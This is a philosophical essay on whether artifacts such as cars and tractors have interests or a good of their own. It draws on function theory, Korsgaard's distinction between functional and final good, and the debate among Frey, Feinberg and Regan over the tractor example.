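# Whether a Machine Has a Good of Its Own: Function, Interests and the Maintenance of a Car

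## The argument from a car's purpose to its interests

People often say that running an engine without oil is bad for a car, without supposing that the car suffers. Philosophers disagree about whether such remarks are literally true, and about whether any harm falls on the car or only on the people who want to drive it. These questions belong to the theory of value, which studies what it is for something to be good or bad, and to environmental ethics, where they arose from discussions about trees.

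Biocentrism is the view that all living things, conscious or not, are morally considerable, meaning that moral agents must take their interests into account for their own sake. Sentientism is the view that only beings able to feel have interests or count morally. Biocentrists have to explain how anything can be good or bad for an oak, which feels nothing. They usually say that the parts of an oak work together towards ends such as growth and survival, and that whatever helps the parts do this is good for the oak. In *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, Moosavi calls this reasoning the function argument. But the parts of a car work together too, and critics of biocentrism use cars and knives as counterexamples. If organisation towards ends is enough for having interests, they argue, then a car has interests. Philosophers call this objection the problem of scope.

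The critics take the result to be absurd. One can also run the same reasoning forwards, as an argument on the car's behalf:

1. A car has a purpose.
2. Damage stops it from fulfilling that purpose.
3. What stops a thing from fulfilling its purpose is bad for it.
4. What is bad for a thing is against its interests.
5. So a car has an interest in continuing to function.
6. Interests give others reasons to protect them.
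7. So someone ought to maintain the car.

The philosopher John Basl accepts the argument only as far as step 5. He holds that cars have interests but that those interests have no moral importance.

### What a car and its parts are for

Steps 1 and 2 are close to undisputed. On the standard philosophical definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* traces back to Aristotle, an artifact is an object that someone intentionally made, by modifying materials, for some purpose. The definition has borderline cases. People can wear a path through a garden without meaning to, and it may look exactly like one laid on purpose. When someone uses a shell from the beach as a paperweight, it is hard to say whether carrying it home, washing it or polishing it made it an artifact. A car, however, is a clear case. It may also serve other purposes, such as making money for the manufacturer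 or impressing the owner's neighbours, but step 1 only requires that carrying people is one of them. Step 2 holds if it is restricted to damage that affects how the car works, which excludes a scratch in the paint.

Most of the philosophical work on function concerns parts and not wholes. In 1973 Larry Wright proposed a definition with two clauses, which McShane (2019), in *Against etiological function accounts of interests*, takes as the starting point of the modern debate. The function of X is Z when

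- (a) X is there because it does Z, and
- (b) Z results from X's being there.

McShane's example of a part with a function is a car's oil pump, which circulates oil around the engine's moving parts. Circulating oil meets both of Wright's clauses, because engineers put the pump there to circulate oil (a) and the circulation results from the pump's being there (b). The pump also makes noise, adds weight and uses a little of the engine's power. These effects meet clause (b) because they also result from the pump's being there, but they fail clause (a) because nobody installed the pump to produce them. The definition therefore doesn't count them as functions of the pump.

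Wright wanted one definition of function for both watches and hearts. The second hand is on the watch because a designer saw that it makes seconds easier to read, and the heart is in the body because natural selection favoured animals whose hearts pumped blood. This idea led to the selection-history account, on which a part's function is the effect for which nature or a designer selected it. The appeal to selection matters for step 2. A seized oil pump circulates nothing, so on a strict reading of clause (b) it would have no function and could not count as failing to perform one. If its function depends on what designers chose such pumps to do, the seized pump keeps its function and malfunctions. The main rival discussed in connection with interests is the self-maintenance account, on which a part's function is its contribution to keeping the system that contains it in existence. For example,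 the heart's pumping sustains the body, which in turn sustains the heart.

Neither of Wright's two clauses mentions anyone's good. Moosavi discusses an example from the philosopher Mark Bedau that illustrates this. A stick floating down a river brushes against a rock, and the backwash it creates pins it there. The stick stays there because it makes the backwash, and the backwash results from the stick's being there. Yet Bedau denies that the stick is there *in order to* make a backwash. Moosavi adds that even if we granted the stick an end in some thin sense, it would be a further question whether the stick gained anything from achieving it, and a stick does not seem to be the kind of thing that gains from being stuck. The example is a natural case, and a defender of the car can fairly reply that engineers, unlike rivers, do things in order to bring about results. That reply shows that the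 car has a purpose, but not who is better off when the car fulfills it.

### Good cars, and what is good for them

Plato already connects a thing's goodness with its work in *Republic* Book 1, where Socrates explains a thing's end as the work that only it can do, or that it does better than anything else. A dagger or a chisel can cut a vine-branch, but a pruning-hook made for the job cuts it better, so cutting vine-branches is the pruning-hook's end. Whatever has an end also has an excellence that lets it do its work well, and a corresponding defect that makes it fail, as blindness makes eyes fail. Socrates then argues that the soul's ends include deliberating, commanding and living, and that its excellence is justice. The just soul therefore lives well, and whoever lives well is happy.

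In the last step of his argument, Socrates infers that a soul that does its work well also fares well. He infers this only of the soul, and does not suggest that a pruning-hook fares well or badly depending on how sharp it is.

Aristotle makes a similar move in *Nicomachean Ethics*, Book I. For anything that has a function, he writes, "the good and the 'well' is thought to reside in the function". A lyre-player's function is to play the lyre, and a good lyre-player's is to play it well. Aristotle asks whether human beings as such have a function, sets aside nutrition and growth (which plants share) and perception (which horses and oxen share), and arrives at a life of activity guided by reason. The human good is then to carry on that activity with excellence. This conclusion is about what is good for a human being to have or do, not only about what makes someone a good human being. Aristotle's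 examples in reaching it are craftsmen, performers and parts of the body. He mentions instruments a little earlier in the same chapter, where he lists flutes among the things we choose for the sake of something else. Both passages support a standard of excellence for tools, but as far as I can find, neither attributes well-being to them.

In his 1956 article *Good and Evil*, Geach explains how such a standard works through the grammar of "good". If you see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car, together you know that it is a red car. You could not learn that it was a good car by combining "good" from one of you with "car" from the other, because "good" has no definite content until a noun supplies it. "Big" behaves similarly, which is why a big flea is not a big animal. Geach also points out that someone who does not know what hygrometers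 are for does not yet know what "good hygrometer" means. What makes a car good therefore depends on what cars are for, and a good getaway car may have to meet different tests from a good taxi.

Geach also insists that calling something good in this sense describes it without necessarily recommending it. Calling a man a good burglar does not commend him, and calling something a good car affects people's choices only if they want a car. On this account, a car's goodness gives a buyer a reason to choose it but gives nobody a reason to do anything for the car's sake.

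Four claims are easy to confuse here: that this is a good car, that oil is good for it, that it has interests, and that its interests count morally. One can hold some of these without the others. A car with weak brakes and a leaking roof needs lubrication as much as any other, so what is good for a car does not depend on its being a good one. To say that oil is good for a car is to say, at a minimum, that oil keeps it working. Christine Korsgaard calls this functional good and distinguishes it from final good, which is good from a being's own point of view. To say that the car has interests is to say that the car itself can be better or worse off. Having interests would still not be enough to make the car count morally, since, as Moosavi points out, it is at best a necessary condition for moral considerability.

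### Where the argument can fail

Steps 3 and 4 depend on what "bad for the car" means. If it means only "a hindrance to the car's working", step 3 is true almost by definition, but step 4 needs an argument that such a hindrance is a loss for the car. If it means "harmful to the car itself", step 4 is easy, but step 3 needs a defence, because it then means that a thing with a purpose is worse off whenever something frustrates that purpose. If the move from a seized engine to a harmed car feels effortless, that is probably because "bad for" has changed its meaning between the steps.

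Ordinary speech does not settle which reading is right. Moosavi observes that when people say handwashing is good for a chef's knife, they typically mean that it is good for the knife's functioning, not for the knife itself. That seems correct about knives. But McShane notes that people say just as readily that poison in the roots is bad for an oak, and that this does not sound like mere metaphor. A sentientist will call both remarks loose talk, while Basl would take both literally. Because people use the same words in both cases, any difference must come from the oak and the knife.

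A better test is to ask who benefits when something achieves its end. Moosavi grants that somebody usually does, but the beneficiary may not be the thing that has the end. Her eyes are for seeing, and she benefits when they see. Her exercise routine has the purpose of making her fitter, but it would be odd to say that the routine is better off when she gets fit. Step 3 holds for a car only if the car differs from an exercise routine in this respect. Steps 1 and 2 give no reason to think it does, since a routine also has a purpose, and an injury to the person following it can stop it from fulfilling that purpose.

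McShane attacks the same link as it appears in the selection-history account. She argues that the explanation of how a part came to be there is a fact about the past, while benefit and harm concern what happens to a thing now and later. The two may coincide in favourable circumstances, but nothing guarantees it.

Pointing out that a car does not care what happens to it is not enough to refute step 4, which uses "interests" to mean what benefits a thing. McShane, following Tom Regan's work of 1983, distinguishes between A being interested in X and X being in A's interest. Vaccination is in a toddler's interest even if the toddler takes no interest in it or objects to it, and a gambler can be intensely interested in a game that is ruining him.

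The sentientist can still make a stronger claim, that nothing can benefit a being that cannot feel. The toddler is not a counterexample, because toddlers can feel and will one day be glad not to have had measles. But the claim needs an argument, and biocentrists reject it because they think an oak can benefit without feeling. Anyone who uses it to deny that a car can benefit must also defend it in the case of the oak.

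Step 6 raises a separate difficulty. With people and animals we pass from interests to reasons without noticing, perhaps because we are thinking of beings to whom things matter. A car's interests, if it had any, would consist only in being open to benefit, and it is not obvious that such interests give us equally strong reasons, or any. Stopping at step 5 also has a problem. Moosavi presses Basl to explain why the interests of artifacts are insignificant if they are real, and she finds his answer unconvincing. It may be simpler to deny that the car has interests.

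Step 7 adds the demand that someone in particular act. Another exchange in *Republic Book 1* bears on this demand. Socrates maintains that every art serves its subject, as medicine serves the good of the body and horsemanship the good of the horse. Thrasymachus scoffs that shepherds fatten their sheep for their own good or their master's. Socrates replies that the shepherd's art, taken strictly, is concerned only with the good of the flock, and that making money is a different art. They can argue about this because both assume that a sheep has a good which the shepherd might serve or neglect. A mechanic who changes the oil every year does the job well by the standards of the trade, and those standards would be the same whether the work was for the car's sake or the driver's.

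## What it means for something to be good for a car

The right petrol and an occasional drive are good for a car, and standing idle for too long is bad for it. In *Animal Selves and the Good*, Korsgaard accepts such remarks and gives them a definite meaning, but she denies that the car has a good of the sort that might matter morally. She distinguishes two senses of "good for", which match the two readings of step 3 in the argument on the car's behalf, and mostly explains how they are related.

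### A coveted post and a plate of broccoli

Suppose Alfred gets a job he has long wanted, and his doctor tells him to eat more broccoli. Both are good for him, but apparently for different reasons. The job is good for him because he wants it and will enjoy it. The broccoli would be good for him even if he hated it, because of what it does for his body. In her lecture handout *The Human Good*, Korsgaard describes this as the difference between a good effect on an animal's functioning and an effect that is good from the animal's own point of view.

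An obvious way to connect the two is to treat the broccoli as a means. It keeps Alfred healthy, and health lets him take up the post and enjoy whatever else is good in his life. Korsgaard thinks most philosophers believe something like this. Hedonists, who identify the good with pleasure, value health because it is pleasant and wards off pain. Those who identify the good with getting what one wants point out that people want to be healthy. Others think some things are good whether or not anyone wants them, and they can include health among these. On all these views, it is a contingent fact that what keeps Alfred working also makes his life good from his point of view.

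Korsgaard thinks the connection between health and enjoyment is closer than that. An animal keeps itself alive by moving around and responding to what it perceives. This would not work unless it generally found what was good for it attractive and what was bad for it unpleasant. Feeling well is therefore largely an awareness of being in good condition, and it is also part of that condition. If Alfred stopped taking pleasure in food or company, his doctor would treat that as something wrong with him, and not only as a waste of his good health. So if the broccoli does what the doctor hopes, it is not merely a means to some separate good, because the condition it helps to sustain already includes Alfred's enjoyment of his life.

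Korsgaard counts living up to one's chosen roles and values as part of functioning well as a human being, so Alfred's new job may improve how he functions as well as how he feels. The two can still conflict, for instance if the job leaves him no time to sleep. Korsgaard leaves it to the person to settle such conflicts.

### The car's functional good

Nobody would say that a car enjoys its work, but part of this account applies to cars as well. Korsgaard follows Aristotle in building the functional sense of "good for" out of the idea of a function:

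1. If a thing has a function, it is a good thing of its kind when it has the properties that enable it to perform that function well.
2. Whatever tends to produce or preserve those properties is good for the thing.
3. So anything that has a function also has a good, in the functional sense.

A good car, she says, handles easily, goes fast and gets good mileage, because a car's function is to take people quickly and safely to places they cannot easily reach on foot. Clean oil protects the engine, which the car needs to do any of this. An occasional drive is good for the car because a long spell in the garage drains the battery and can leave flat spots on the tyres. The drive also wears the brake pads a little, but this does not make it bad for the car overall, since the definition concerns what *tends* to keep the car working.

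In the handout, Korsgaard distinguishes a thing's purpose, which is what it does, from its function, which is how it does it. This usage differs from the one in her discussion of cars. A radio's purposes include broadcasting music and warning people of emergencies, and its function is roughly to transmit electromagnetic waves and make them audible. By that standard, a car's purpose is to take people places, and its function is something like burning fuel to turn its wheels.

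It rarely matters whether we judge a car by how it was built to work or by how its owner uses it, but it would if a farmer started keeping hens in an old saloon car. As a henhouse, the car gains nothing from fresh oil and might benefit from a hole in the door. It still needs oil to work as it was built to, although the farmer has no reason to buy any. Korsgaard could accept both verdicts, since she allows that a thing's function may be its usual one or one we assign to it for a specific purpose. On her view, what is good for the car depends on which function we have in mind.

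None of the three steps involves the car's point of view. Korsgaard says explicitly that a whetstone is not good from a knife's point of view, nor is good petrol from a car's, because knives and cars have no points of view. So if oil is good for a car in this functional sense, it does not follow that the car has something to gain.

### What an animal has and a car lacks

We judge cars and teachers by how well they do their work. We also call lives good and some ends worth pursuing for their own sake, but lives and ends do not have functions. Korsgaard therefore needs a second sense of "good". To call something an end is to say that we do not value it merely for some further purpose, which raises the question of what standard we judge it by. Korsgaard answers that a final good is a functional good that a creature experiences as good and pursues.

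Korsgaard's first addition is self-maintenance. In *Fellow Creatures* (2004), a lecture that shares its main title with her 2018 book, she describes a car as matter arranged so as to travel at high speeds "under human guidance", and a living thing as matter arranged so as to maintain and reproduce that arrangement. A living thing's materials are fragile and keep wearing out, but it takes in food and turns it into new parts of itself. A car does not generally go looking for better petrol, as she remarks in *Animal Selves and the Good*, and when its materials wear out, a mechanic has to replace them.

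A thing can maintain itself without having a final good. A plant maintains itself, but on Korsgaard's account rain is good for it only in the functional sense in which a whetstone is good for a knife. Final goods came into the world with animals. An animal represents its surroundings through its senses and acts on what it perceives. For this to keep it alive, its experience has to be "valenced", so that things strike it as welcome or unwelcome, roughly in line with whether they are good or bad for it. A hungry animal wants food and goes to get it, so what was functionally good for the animal has become an end it pursues. *Précis of Fellow Creatures* (Korsgaard 2022), which summarises the 2018 book, gives the same order of development.

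This also supplies the missing standard. When we say that a cow's life is going well in the final sense, we mean that she is functioning well, and we are looking at this as if from her own point of view. The farmer may value her life for the milk, but that does not make it a good life for her.

Korsgaard treats the pursuit of ends as a matter of degree. A dull fish that keeps biting at floating tinsel may be trying to eat, or it may only be snapping at something bright, and there is probably little difference from the fish's point of view. A cleverer fish that gives up once it finds the tinsel inedible was trying to eat. An ordinary car does not pursue ends even to the degree that the dull fish does. Its fuel light comes on when the tank is nearly empty, but an empty tank is not unpleasant for the car, and the driver, not the car, looks for a filling station. A machine could still qualify,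 since Korsgaard would count a conscious machine that pursued its own functional good as an animal.

Biocentrists cannot use Korsgaard's account to solve the problem of scope, which is to explain why an oak has a morally significant good when a car lacks one. She avoids the problem because she holds that oaks and cars each have a functional good but no final good, the kind that might matter morally. Unlike the car, the oak looks after itself, but in her view that difference alone does not give it a final good.

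### The lubricated automobile

The philosopher Leonard Katz makes a similar distinction in his Princeton dissertation, *Hedonism as Metaphysics of Mind and Value* (1986). He says that automobiles and government agencies appear to have fixed functions, and that whatever helps them perform those functions is for their good. His examples are lubricating an automobile and replacing the Administrator of the US Environmental Protection Agency. Unlike our own good, he adds, this kind of good "seems not to be a good for the thing itself".

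Something can be for the car's good without being good for the car itself if "good for the car itself" means that the car is better off, and "the car's good" means a standard for judging its condition. Lubrication improves the car by that standard. In Korsgaard's terms, it serves the car's functional good, and the car has no final good for it to serve. If a thing can have an interest only in what benefits it, Katz's automobile has a good but no interests, and the argument fails at step 4.

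Katz mentions two features of artifacts that could explain the difference. The first is that artifacts have their functions because people conceived or intended them to have them. This is close to Paul Taylor's claim that a machine's goals derive from its makers' goals. The second is that artifacts seem to lack our capacity for faring well or badly. Katz rests the contrast on this capacity, and he seems right to. If parents had a child because they wanted someone to take over the farm, their intention would give her existence a purpose, but she would still fare well or badly, and she might fare better by leaving. If a freak accident in a scrapyard could assemble a car without a designer, that car would be no more able to fare well than one from a factory.

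Katz puts all this in terms of how things seem. Korsgaard goes further and says that the capacity consists in experiencing one's own condition as good or bad and acting on that experience. Her treatment of institutions is also close to his. She allows that something can be good for a state or an organisation, but believes, without arguing for it, that all such value depends on value for individual creatures. The value of a reform that is good for an environmental agency would then depend on its value for people who breathe cleaner air, or for someone else whose life it affects. One might say the same of a car, whose good would then depend on the good of the people who travel in it.

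### Tools as parts of their users

In *On Having a Good* (2014), Korsgaard argues that the concept of being good *for* someone is prior to the concept of being good, in the sense in which final ends are good, so everything good must be good for someone. She admits that this seems to conflict with some firm intuitions. A world full of happy people and animals seems better than a world full of miserable ones, even if the two worlds have different inhabitants and the first is better for nobody. In *Selections from The Natural History of the Good* (2025), draft chapters of a book, she replies that anyone choosing which world to create would owe the better one to whoever came to live in it, so the happy world is better for them.

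In the draft, Korsgaard extends the claim to tools. She holds that a hammer is good because it is good for carpenters, although it is natural to think that it is good for carpenters because it is good at pounding in nails. A hammer's function is to enable a *person* to pound in nails, and she suggests thinking of it as a prosthetic device. This is why a good hammer must be heavy enough to drive the nail but light enough for the carpenter to control. Lightness does not make the hammer itself better at pounding, but it makes the carpenter better at pounding with it. Even the heavy flat head is a virtue only in relation to a creature with arms and hands. The hammer would not work at all for a fish, so its goodness is goodness for a certain kind of user.

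A driver has to be able to reach the pedals, turn the wheel without great strength and see the mirrors from the seat. When Korsgaard says that a good car handles easily, she is describing a relation between the car and a driver.

It is less clear how to understand the claim that oil is good for the car. Korsgaard gives a similar example in the draft, that cleaning the filter is good for an air conditioner. She calls this use of "good for" analogous to good-for-someone and postpones it to the second part of the book, where she plans to discuss which kinds of things have a good. A vacuum cleaner with a full dust bag illustrates two ways to develop the analogy. On a moderate reading, the full bag is bad for the vacuum cleaner in the functional sense, because it weakens the suction, and we care about the suction because someone wants a clean carpet. On a stronger reading, the full bag is bad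 only for the person cleaning, and "bad for the vacuum cleaner" is a figure of speech.

A vacuum cleaner left in a cupboard cleans nothing, which supports the stronger reading. If its function is to enable someone to clean, then the person and the machine perform that function together, and the machine is incomplete by itself. Elsewhere in the draft, Korsgaard discusses Aristotle's remark that a dead hand is a hand in name only, since a hand can do its work only as part of a living body. She uses the comparison to make a point about what it is to have a good and does not apply it to tools, but the same point could be made about a prosthesis. If a tool has no function apart from a user, it is hard to see how it could have a functional good apart from one. Such a machine would have neither kind of good, and step 3 would be false of it even when "bad for" means only "a hindrance to its working".

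The way we talk provides some evidence against the stronger reading. If an owner wants his engine to seize so that he can claim on the insurance, running it without oil serves his plan but is still bad for the car. "Bad for the car" therefore cannot mean "bad for the owner". A defender could reply that it means "bad for anyone who wants to use the car as a car", whether or not the actual owner does. *Animal Selves and the Good* supports this reply. Korsgaard says there that sharpening is good for a knife, but adds that she is speaking from the point of view of a human being who sometimes has to cut things. This reply seems to rescue the stronger reading, but it leaves little difference between that reading and the moderate one, since both sides agree that oil keeps the engine running and that only people have anything at stake.

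An ordinary car seems incomplete in the way that a hammer is. A hammer does nothing until someone swings it, and a car does not take anyone anywhere until someone steers it. Korsgaard's 2004 description also makes human guidance part of what a car is. The car's parts, however, can perform their functions with nobody at the wheel. Once someone has started the engine, it circulates its own oil and regulates its own temperature even if the driver gets out. So if the car is incomplete, it would not follow that the oil does nothing for the engine, only that the engine's work is part of a larger activity that needs a driver.

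The point is much weaker for a robotic vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock and empties itself, or for a driverless taxi, because nobody wields these machines as they would a hammer. Korsgaard hedges her contrast between artifacts and organisms, conceding that we are getting better at building machines that are "in various ways self-maintaining". Anyone who denies tools a functional good because they cannot act alone should be ready to grant one to some robots. The case against a *final* good, however, never depended on the need for a user. The robot may clean the floor without help, but the clean floor matters to the householder, and we have no reason to think it matters to the robot.

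### Whether final good can grow out of functional good

Korsgaard explains final good as functional good that a creature pursues, so her account requires organisms to have functions. In *Animal Selves and the Good* she raises a serious objection to the claim that they do. Natural selection favours animals that live long enough to reproduce, and most animals then age and die even if they avoid every accident. If ageing is part of how an animal is built, it is unclear why its function would be to maintain itself. Perhaps only the species maintains itself, and species go extinct too. Without functions, organisms would have no functional good from which a final good could develop.

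She replies that claims about functional good depend on a point of view. Water is good for her from the point of view of someone who wants to go on living. Ageing may be built into her body, but she does not seek it as an end or enjoy it for its own sake. It is therefore not normally part of her final good, and she concludes that it is not part of her functional good either.

This looks circular, as Korsgaard notices, because she first explained final good in terms of functional good and now uses final good to decide what counts as functional good. Her answer concerns what the word "me" refers to. When an organism becomes conscious, it acquires a self, a more or less unified subject that can find its way around the world and carry out its projects. What is functionally good for *me* is whatever maintains the aspects of me that support this self. Ageing may be good for my genes or my species,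 but it does not help to maintain me.

The answer removes the circularity, but it gives consciousness a larger role than the original account did. A sentientist can then ask why self-maintenance is needed. A being that felt pleasure and pain but did nothing to maintain itself would seem to have a good, since its experiences could be better or worse for it.

I think Korsgaard's best response uses an example she introduces for a slightly different purpose. Human beings evolved to crave salt and fatty foods as a precaution against lean times. Where lean times never come, satisfying the craving harms us, and she holds that it does not serve our final good either, however pleasant it is. Pleasure can therefore mislead us about what is good for us, and we need another standard, good functioning, to tell when it does. Hedonists will answer that the salty diet is bad because of the misery it causes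 later. That explains the most obvious cases, so the example does not refute hedonism, but it does show why someone might include functional good in the theory.

None of this shows that a car has a final good. If a final good requires only feeling, the car has none because it feels nothing. If it also requires self-maintenance, an ordinary car lacks that too. The reply about the self further separates cars from animals, since it makes an animal's functional good depend on the animal's own point of view, while a car's depends on that of its users.

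The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith objects to a later step, from a creature's having a final good to our having a reason to care about it. His objection bears on step 6 of the argument for the car, that interests give others reasons to protect them. According to his *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures* (2021), Korsgaard argues that anyone who acts for reasons must regard their own ends as absolutely good, meaning good from everyone's point of view and so able to belong to a shared good that we pursue together. Consistency then requires them to grant the same standing to the ends of others, including other animals.

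Godfrey-Smith finds an ambiguity in "good from everyone's point of view". Other people may recognise that my goal makes sense for anyone in my situation without having any reason to help me reach it. He imagines that he plans to steal your poorly guarded possessions while you plan to steal his. Each of you can see that the other's plan is reasonable from the other's position without caring about the other's good. He concludes that Korsgaard needs more than the fact that reasonable choices make sense to onlookers if she wants to show that we must care about each other's good.

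Korsgaard also says in the précis that we regard our own good as absolutely valuable simply because things can be good or bad for us. Things can be good or bad for other animals too, so she concludes that we must also value their good. This is a better argument than the one Godfrey-Smith attacks, because it starts from what we value in ourselves and not from whether our plans make sense to others. Godfrey-Smith discusses an earlier version of it and doubts that ordinary choices involve any such commitment. It is indeed hard to see how someone who buys lunch because he is hungry commits himself to the value of every creature that can be hungry, and Korsgaard's case depends on showing that he does.

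Even if the argument succeeds, it would not apply to the car. If "things can be good or bad for us" is taken loosely, the same is true of anything that needs oil. But the diner values his lunch because he is hungry and welcomes the food, not because it keeps a mechanism running. If that commits him to anything, it is to the good of other creatures that can welcome food.

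## Whether a tractor's need for oil is an interest

A tractor that is low on oil does not welcome oil the way a hungry person welcomes lunch. The philosopher R. G. Frey made the tractor a test case for theories of interests in his article "Rights, Interests, Desires and Beliefs" (1979) and his book *Interests and Rights: The Case Against Animals* (1980). He used it to argue that animals, like tractors, have no interests.

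### Frey's argument

Frey was answering the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who argued from interests to rights: whatever has interests has rights, animals have interests, and so animals have rights. As Humphreys (2011) explains in *Rights, Interests and Moral Standing*, one of Frey's ways into the argument was a dispute between two other philosophers. H. J. McCloskey had denied that animals have interests, and Tom Regan had criticised him for it. An obvious way to defend animals here is to say that exercise is in a dog's interest whether or not the dog takes any interest in exercise, just as vaccination is in a toddler's. Frey thought that this made interests too easy to come by. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

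1. Suppose that having interests is just having a good that things can help or harm.
2. A tractor has such a good, since regular oiling keeps it a good tractor and neglect ruins it.
3. So a tractor has an interest in regular oiling.
4. That is absurd.
5. So having interests must take something more than having a good that things can help or harm.

Frey argues that interests require desires, and that desires depend on beliefs. A book collector who wants a Gutenberg Bible believes that his collection lacks one. According to Frey, to believe this is to believe that the sentence "My collection lacks a Gutenberg Bible" is true, and a creature without language cannot believe that a sentence is true. He concludes that a dog has no beliefs, therefore no desires, and therefore no interests, and that it can only be in good or bad condition, like the tractor.

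In a passage from his book, reproduced in the blog post *R. G. Frey on Animal Suffering* (2008), Frey insists that animals are conscious and can suffer. But he thinks they lack the reflective awareness that lets us see our experiences and acts as our own.

Step 5 is much weaker than the conclusion Frey wants. If the tractor has no interests, the reason could be that it has no desires, that it has no feelings or that it is not alive. Only the first reason could also rule out interests in a dog. Frey therefore needs a separate argument that interests require desires, and the tractor example cannot provide one. Basl, who accepts that machines have interests, would object earlier, at step 4.

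### What a car needs and what a child needs

Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, had already tied interests to desires, but in a way that allows animals to have interests. He holds that only beings with interests can have rights, because others must be able to represent and benefit a right-holder. People may have a duty to maintain the Taj Mahal, but they cannot do it for the building's own sake. Feinberg thinks that interests are somehow made out of strivings, and mere things have no "conative life", his term for striving of any kind.

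Feinberg distinguishes two meanings of "A needs X" to explain why the needs we attribute to things are not interests. The first is that X is necessary for A to achieve a goal or perform a function, whether or not that goal or function is worth anything. The second is that X is good for A and that A would be harmed without it. An automobile needs petrol and oil in the first sense, because it won't work without them, but, as Feinberg puts it, "it is no tragedy for it if it runs out". Only a being that already has interests can have needs of the second kind. Arguing that a car has interests because it needs oil would therefore be circular, unless we had some other reason to think that going without oil harms the car.

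Feinberg illustrates the difference with where we direct our sympathy. If Richard Roe's car needs a wash, we direct our sympathy or reproach at Roe, whereas if a child needs a good meal, we feel for the child. This describes our usual reactions, but it is weak evidence about whether cars have interests. Some people feel sorry for an old tractor rusting in a field. Feinberg would answer that they have stopped thinking of it as a mere thing, but whether they are wrong to do so is the point in dispute.

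Feinberg's main argument is that interests consist of desires and aims, which require "something like belief, or cognitive awareness". A creature that wants X wants it because X seems to have some feature the creature is seeking, or because it expects X to lead to something else. Feinberg imagines a creature that comes into existence "wound up" to pursue something, with no idea why, and doubts that such a propensity would count as a desire. A tree similarly grows according to its own nature, but it has no beliefs, so it has no wants and therefore no interests.

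Feinberg says that a tree needs sunlight and water only in the sense in which a car needs petrol, and that plants get their functions from human interests. In his example, we pinch the dead flowers off a bush before it can set seed, it produces more flowers, and we say that it is flourishing. But we have thwarted the bush's own tendency to make seeds, so he concludes that it is our interest in the bush that is thriving. He admits in a footnote that people also say weeds flourish, though this usually serves nobody's interests, and he explains that usage as irony or metaphor.

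The gardening example shows that "flourishing" sometimes expresses our interests, but not that it always does. The claim that plants get their functions from us is harder to accept, since roots took up water long before people existed. Feinberg's account also becomes narrower as it goes on. He first includes in conative life "latent tendencies, direction of growth, and natural fulfillments", all of which an oak has and the Taj Mahal lacks. But when he discusses plants, he says that only strivings that involve something like belief can make up an interest. He explains why *desires* need beliefs, but not why the other items on his list no longer count. A biocentrist could keep the longer list, grant interests to the oak and still deny them to the tractor, which has no direction of growth.

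Feinberg and Frey both make interests depend on desires, and desires on beliefs, but they disagree about what a belief is. Feinberg counts a "brute expectation" as a belief, such as a cat might have while waiting beside a mousehole. He concludes that many higher animals have appetites and rudimentary purposes, and that their welfare consists in satisfying these together. Frey requires a believer to grasp sentences, so on his view the cat has no beliefs. The tractor example doesn't support this requirement, since someone can hold that tractors have no interests because they want nothing, and still think that cats want mice.

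### Being a good tractor and faring well

In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), Regan replied to Frey by separating being a good tractor from faring well. Oil helps a tractor to be good of its kind, but it does not follow that the tractor fares better with oil. Frey's argument requires "a good" to mean the same thing in steps 1 and 2. If it means being good of one's kind, step 2 is true, but Regan has no reason to accept the supposition in step 1, since he never said that interests consist in being good of one's kind. If it means faring well, step 1 is plausible, but step 2 is false of tractors. The absurd conclusion in step 3 does not count against Regan's view on either reading, so it gives him no reason to add desires.

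The distinction also applies to people and other animals, so it does not serve only to exclude machines. Cochrane (2009), in *Do Animals Have an Interest in Liberty?*, draws it using terms from the philosopher Wayne Sumner. Something has perfectionist value if it is a good specimen of its kind, and a life has prudential value if it goes well for the one living it. Cochrane thinks that only prudential value concerns well-being. He points out that someone could devote a life to being a perfect example of *Homo sapiens*, and it would remain an open question whether that life was good for that person. He uses the same distinction to argue against the view that animals are worse off whenever they cannot exercise the natural functions of their species.

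One could ask Regan what faring well is. If it means being in good working order, the tractor can fare well too. If it means getting what one wants, then Frey was right that wants are what the tractor lacks, and it remains to be settled whether dogs want anything. Regan holds that animals, like us, have a welfare that they experience, which separates the dog from the tractor without requiring the dog to have language. Regan (2011), in an essay also called *The Case for Animal Rights*, denies that human and animal welfare differ in kind. By "animal" he means, unless he says otherwise, a mentally normal mammal of a year or more, though he thinks that birds have the same standing and that fish may too.

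Sentientists can reply more simply that feeling is enough to have interests. Sagoff (1984), in *Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics*, attributes this view to the philosopher Peter Singer. Singer allows that one may speak of a tree's "interest" in water, but takes this to mean only that the tree needs water to grow properly, as a car needs oil to function properly. On his view, interests in the full sense belong to beings with experiences such as pleasure and pain. Animal Ethics, in *Animal interests*, similarly defines an interest as whatever is good for someone whose life can go well or badly, and says that animals show their lives can do so by suffering and feeling joy.

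Frey grants that a dog can suffer, which makes this reply hard for him to resist. If suffering involves wanting the pain to stop, the dog has at least one desire without needing language. If it doesn't, the dog can be badly off without desiring anything. Either way, the dog has something at stake that the tractor lacks. Frey could answer that pain matters only to a being with the reflective awareness to recognise the pain as its own. But a newborn baby with colic presumably lacks that awareness too, and few people would conclude that relieving the colic does nothing for the baby.

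Feeling is enough for having interests, but it may not be necessary. Feinberg describes a man whom strangers libel in a distant part of the country. The man never finds out, so he is never hurt or embarrassed, but Feinberg thinks he has still suffered an injury, because he wanted a good reputation and has lost it. If that is right, a being with desires can be worse off without feeling anything. A tractor has neither feelings nor desires, so neither can give it an interest in oil.

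Biocentrists will say that both proposals leave something out. In *Preferences, Health, Interests and Value*, Attfield argues that having preferences is sufficient but not necessary for having interests, and that a capacity for health is also sufficient. On this view, oaks have interests. Attfield means to exclude artefacts, but people also call engines healthy. The engineer G. W. Watson, in *The Care of the Tractor on the Farm*, told a farming conference in the 1920s that a well-kept engine starts with "a healthy purr". If this is only a figure of speech, Attfield needs to explain why a sound oak is literally healthy when a sound engine is not.

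Sumner would reject the appeal to health for another reason. According to Dussault's *Welfare, Health, and the Moral Considerability of Nonsentient Biological Entities*, Sumner criticises accounts on which an organism's own good depends on its biological functions. If those functions supply only a standard for being a good oak, they do not give the oak a good of its own, and its case is the same as that of Regan's tractor.

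### Three meanings of "the tractor needs oil"

Much of this disagreement comes from a sentence that everyone accepts. "The tractor needs oil" can mean at least three things:

- **A condition of working:** if the tractor is to run, it must have oil.
- **The owner's interest:** the owner will lose something if the tractor goes without oil.
- **The tractor's welfare:** the tractor itself will be worse off without oil.

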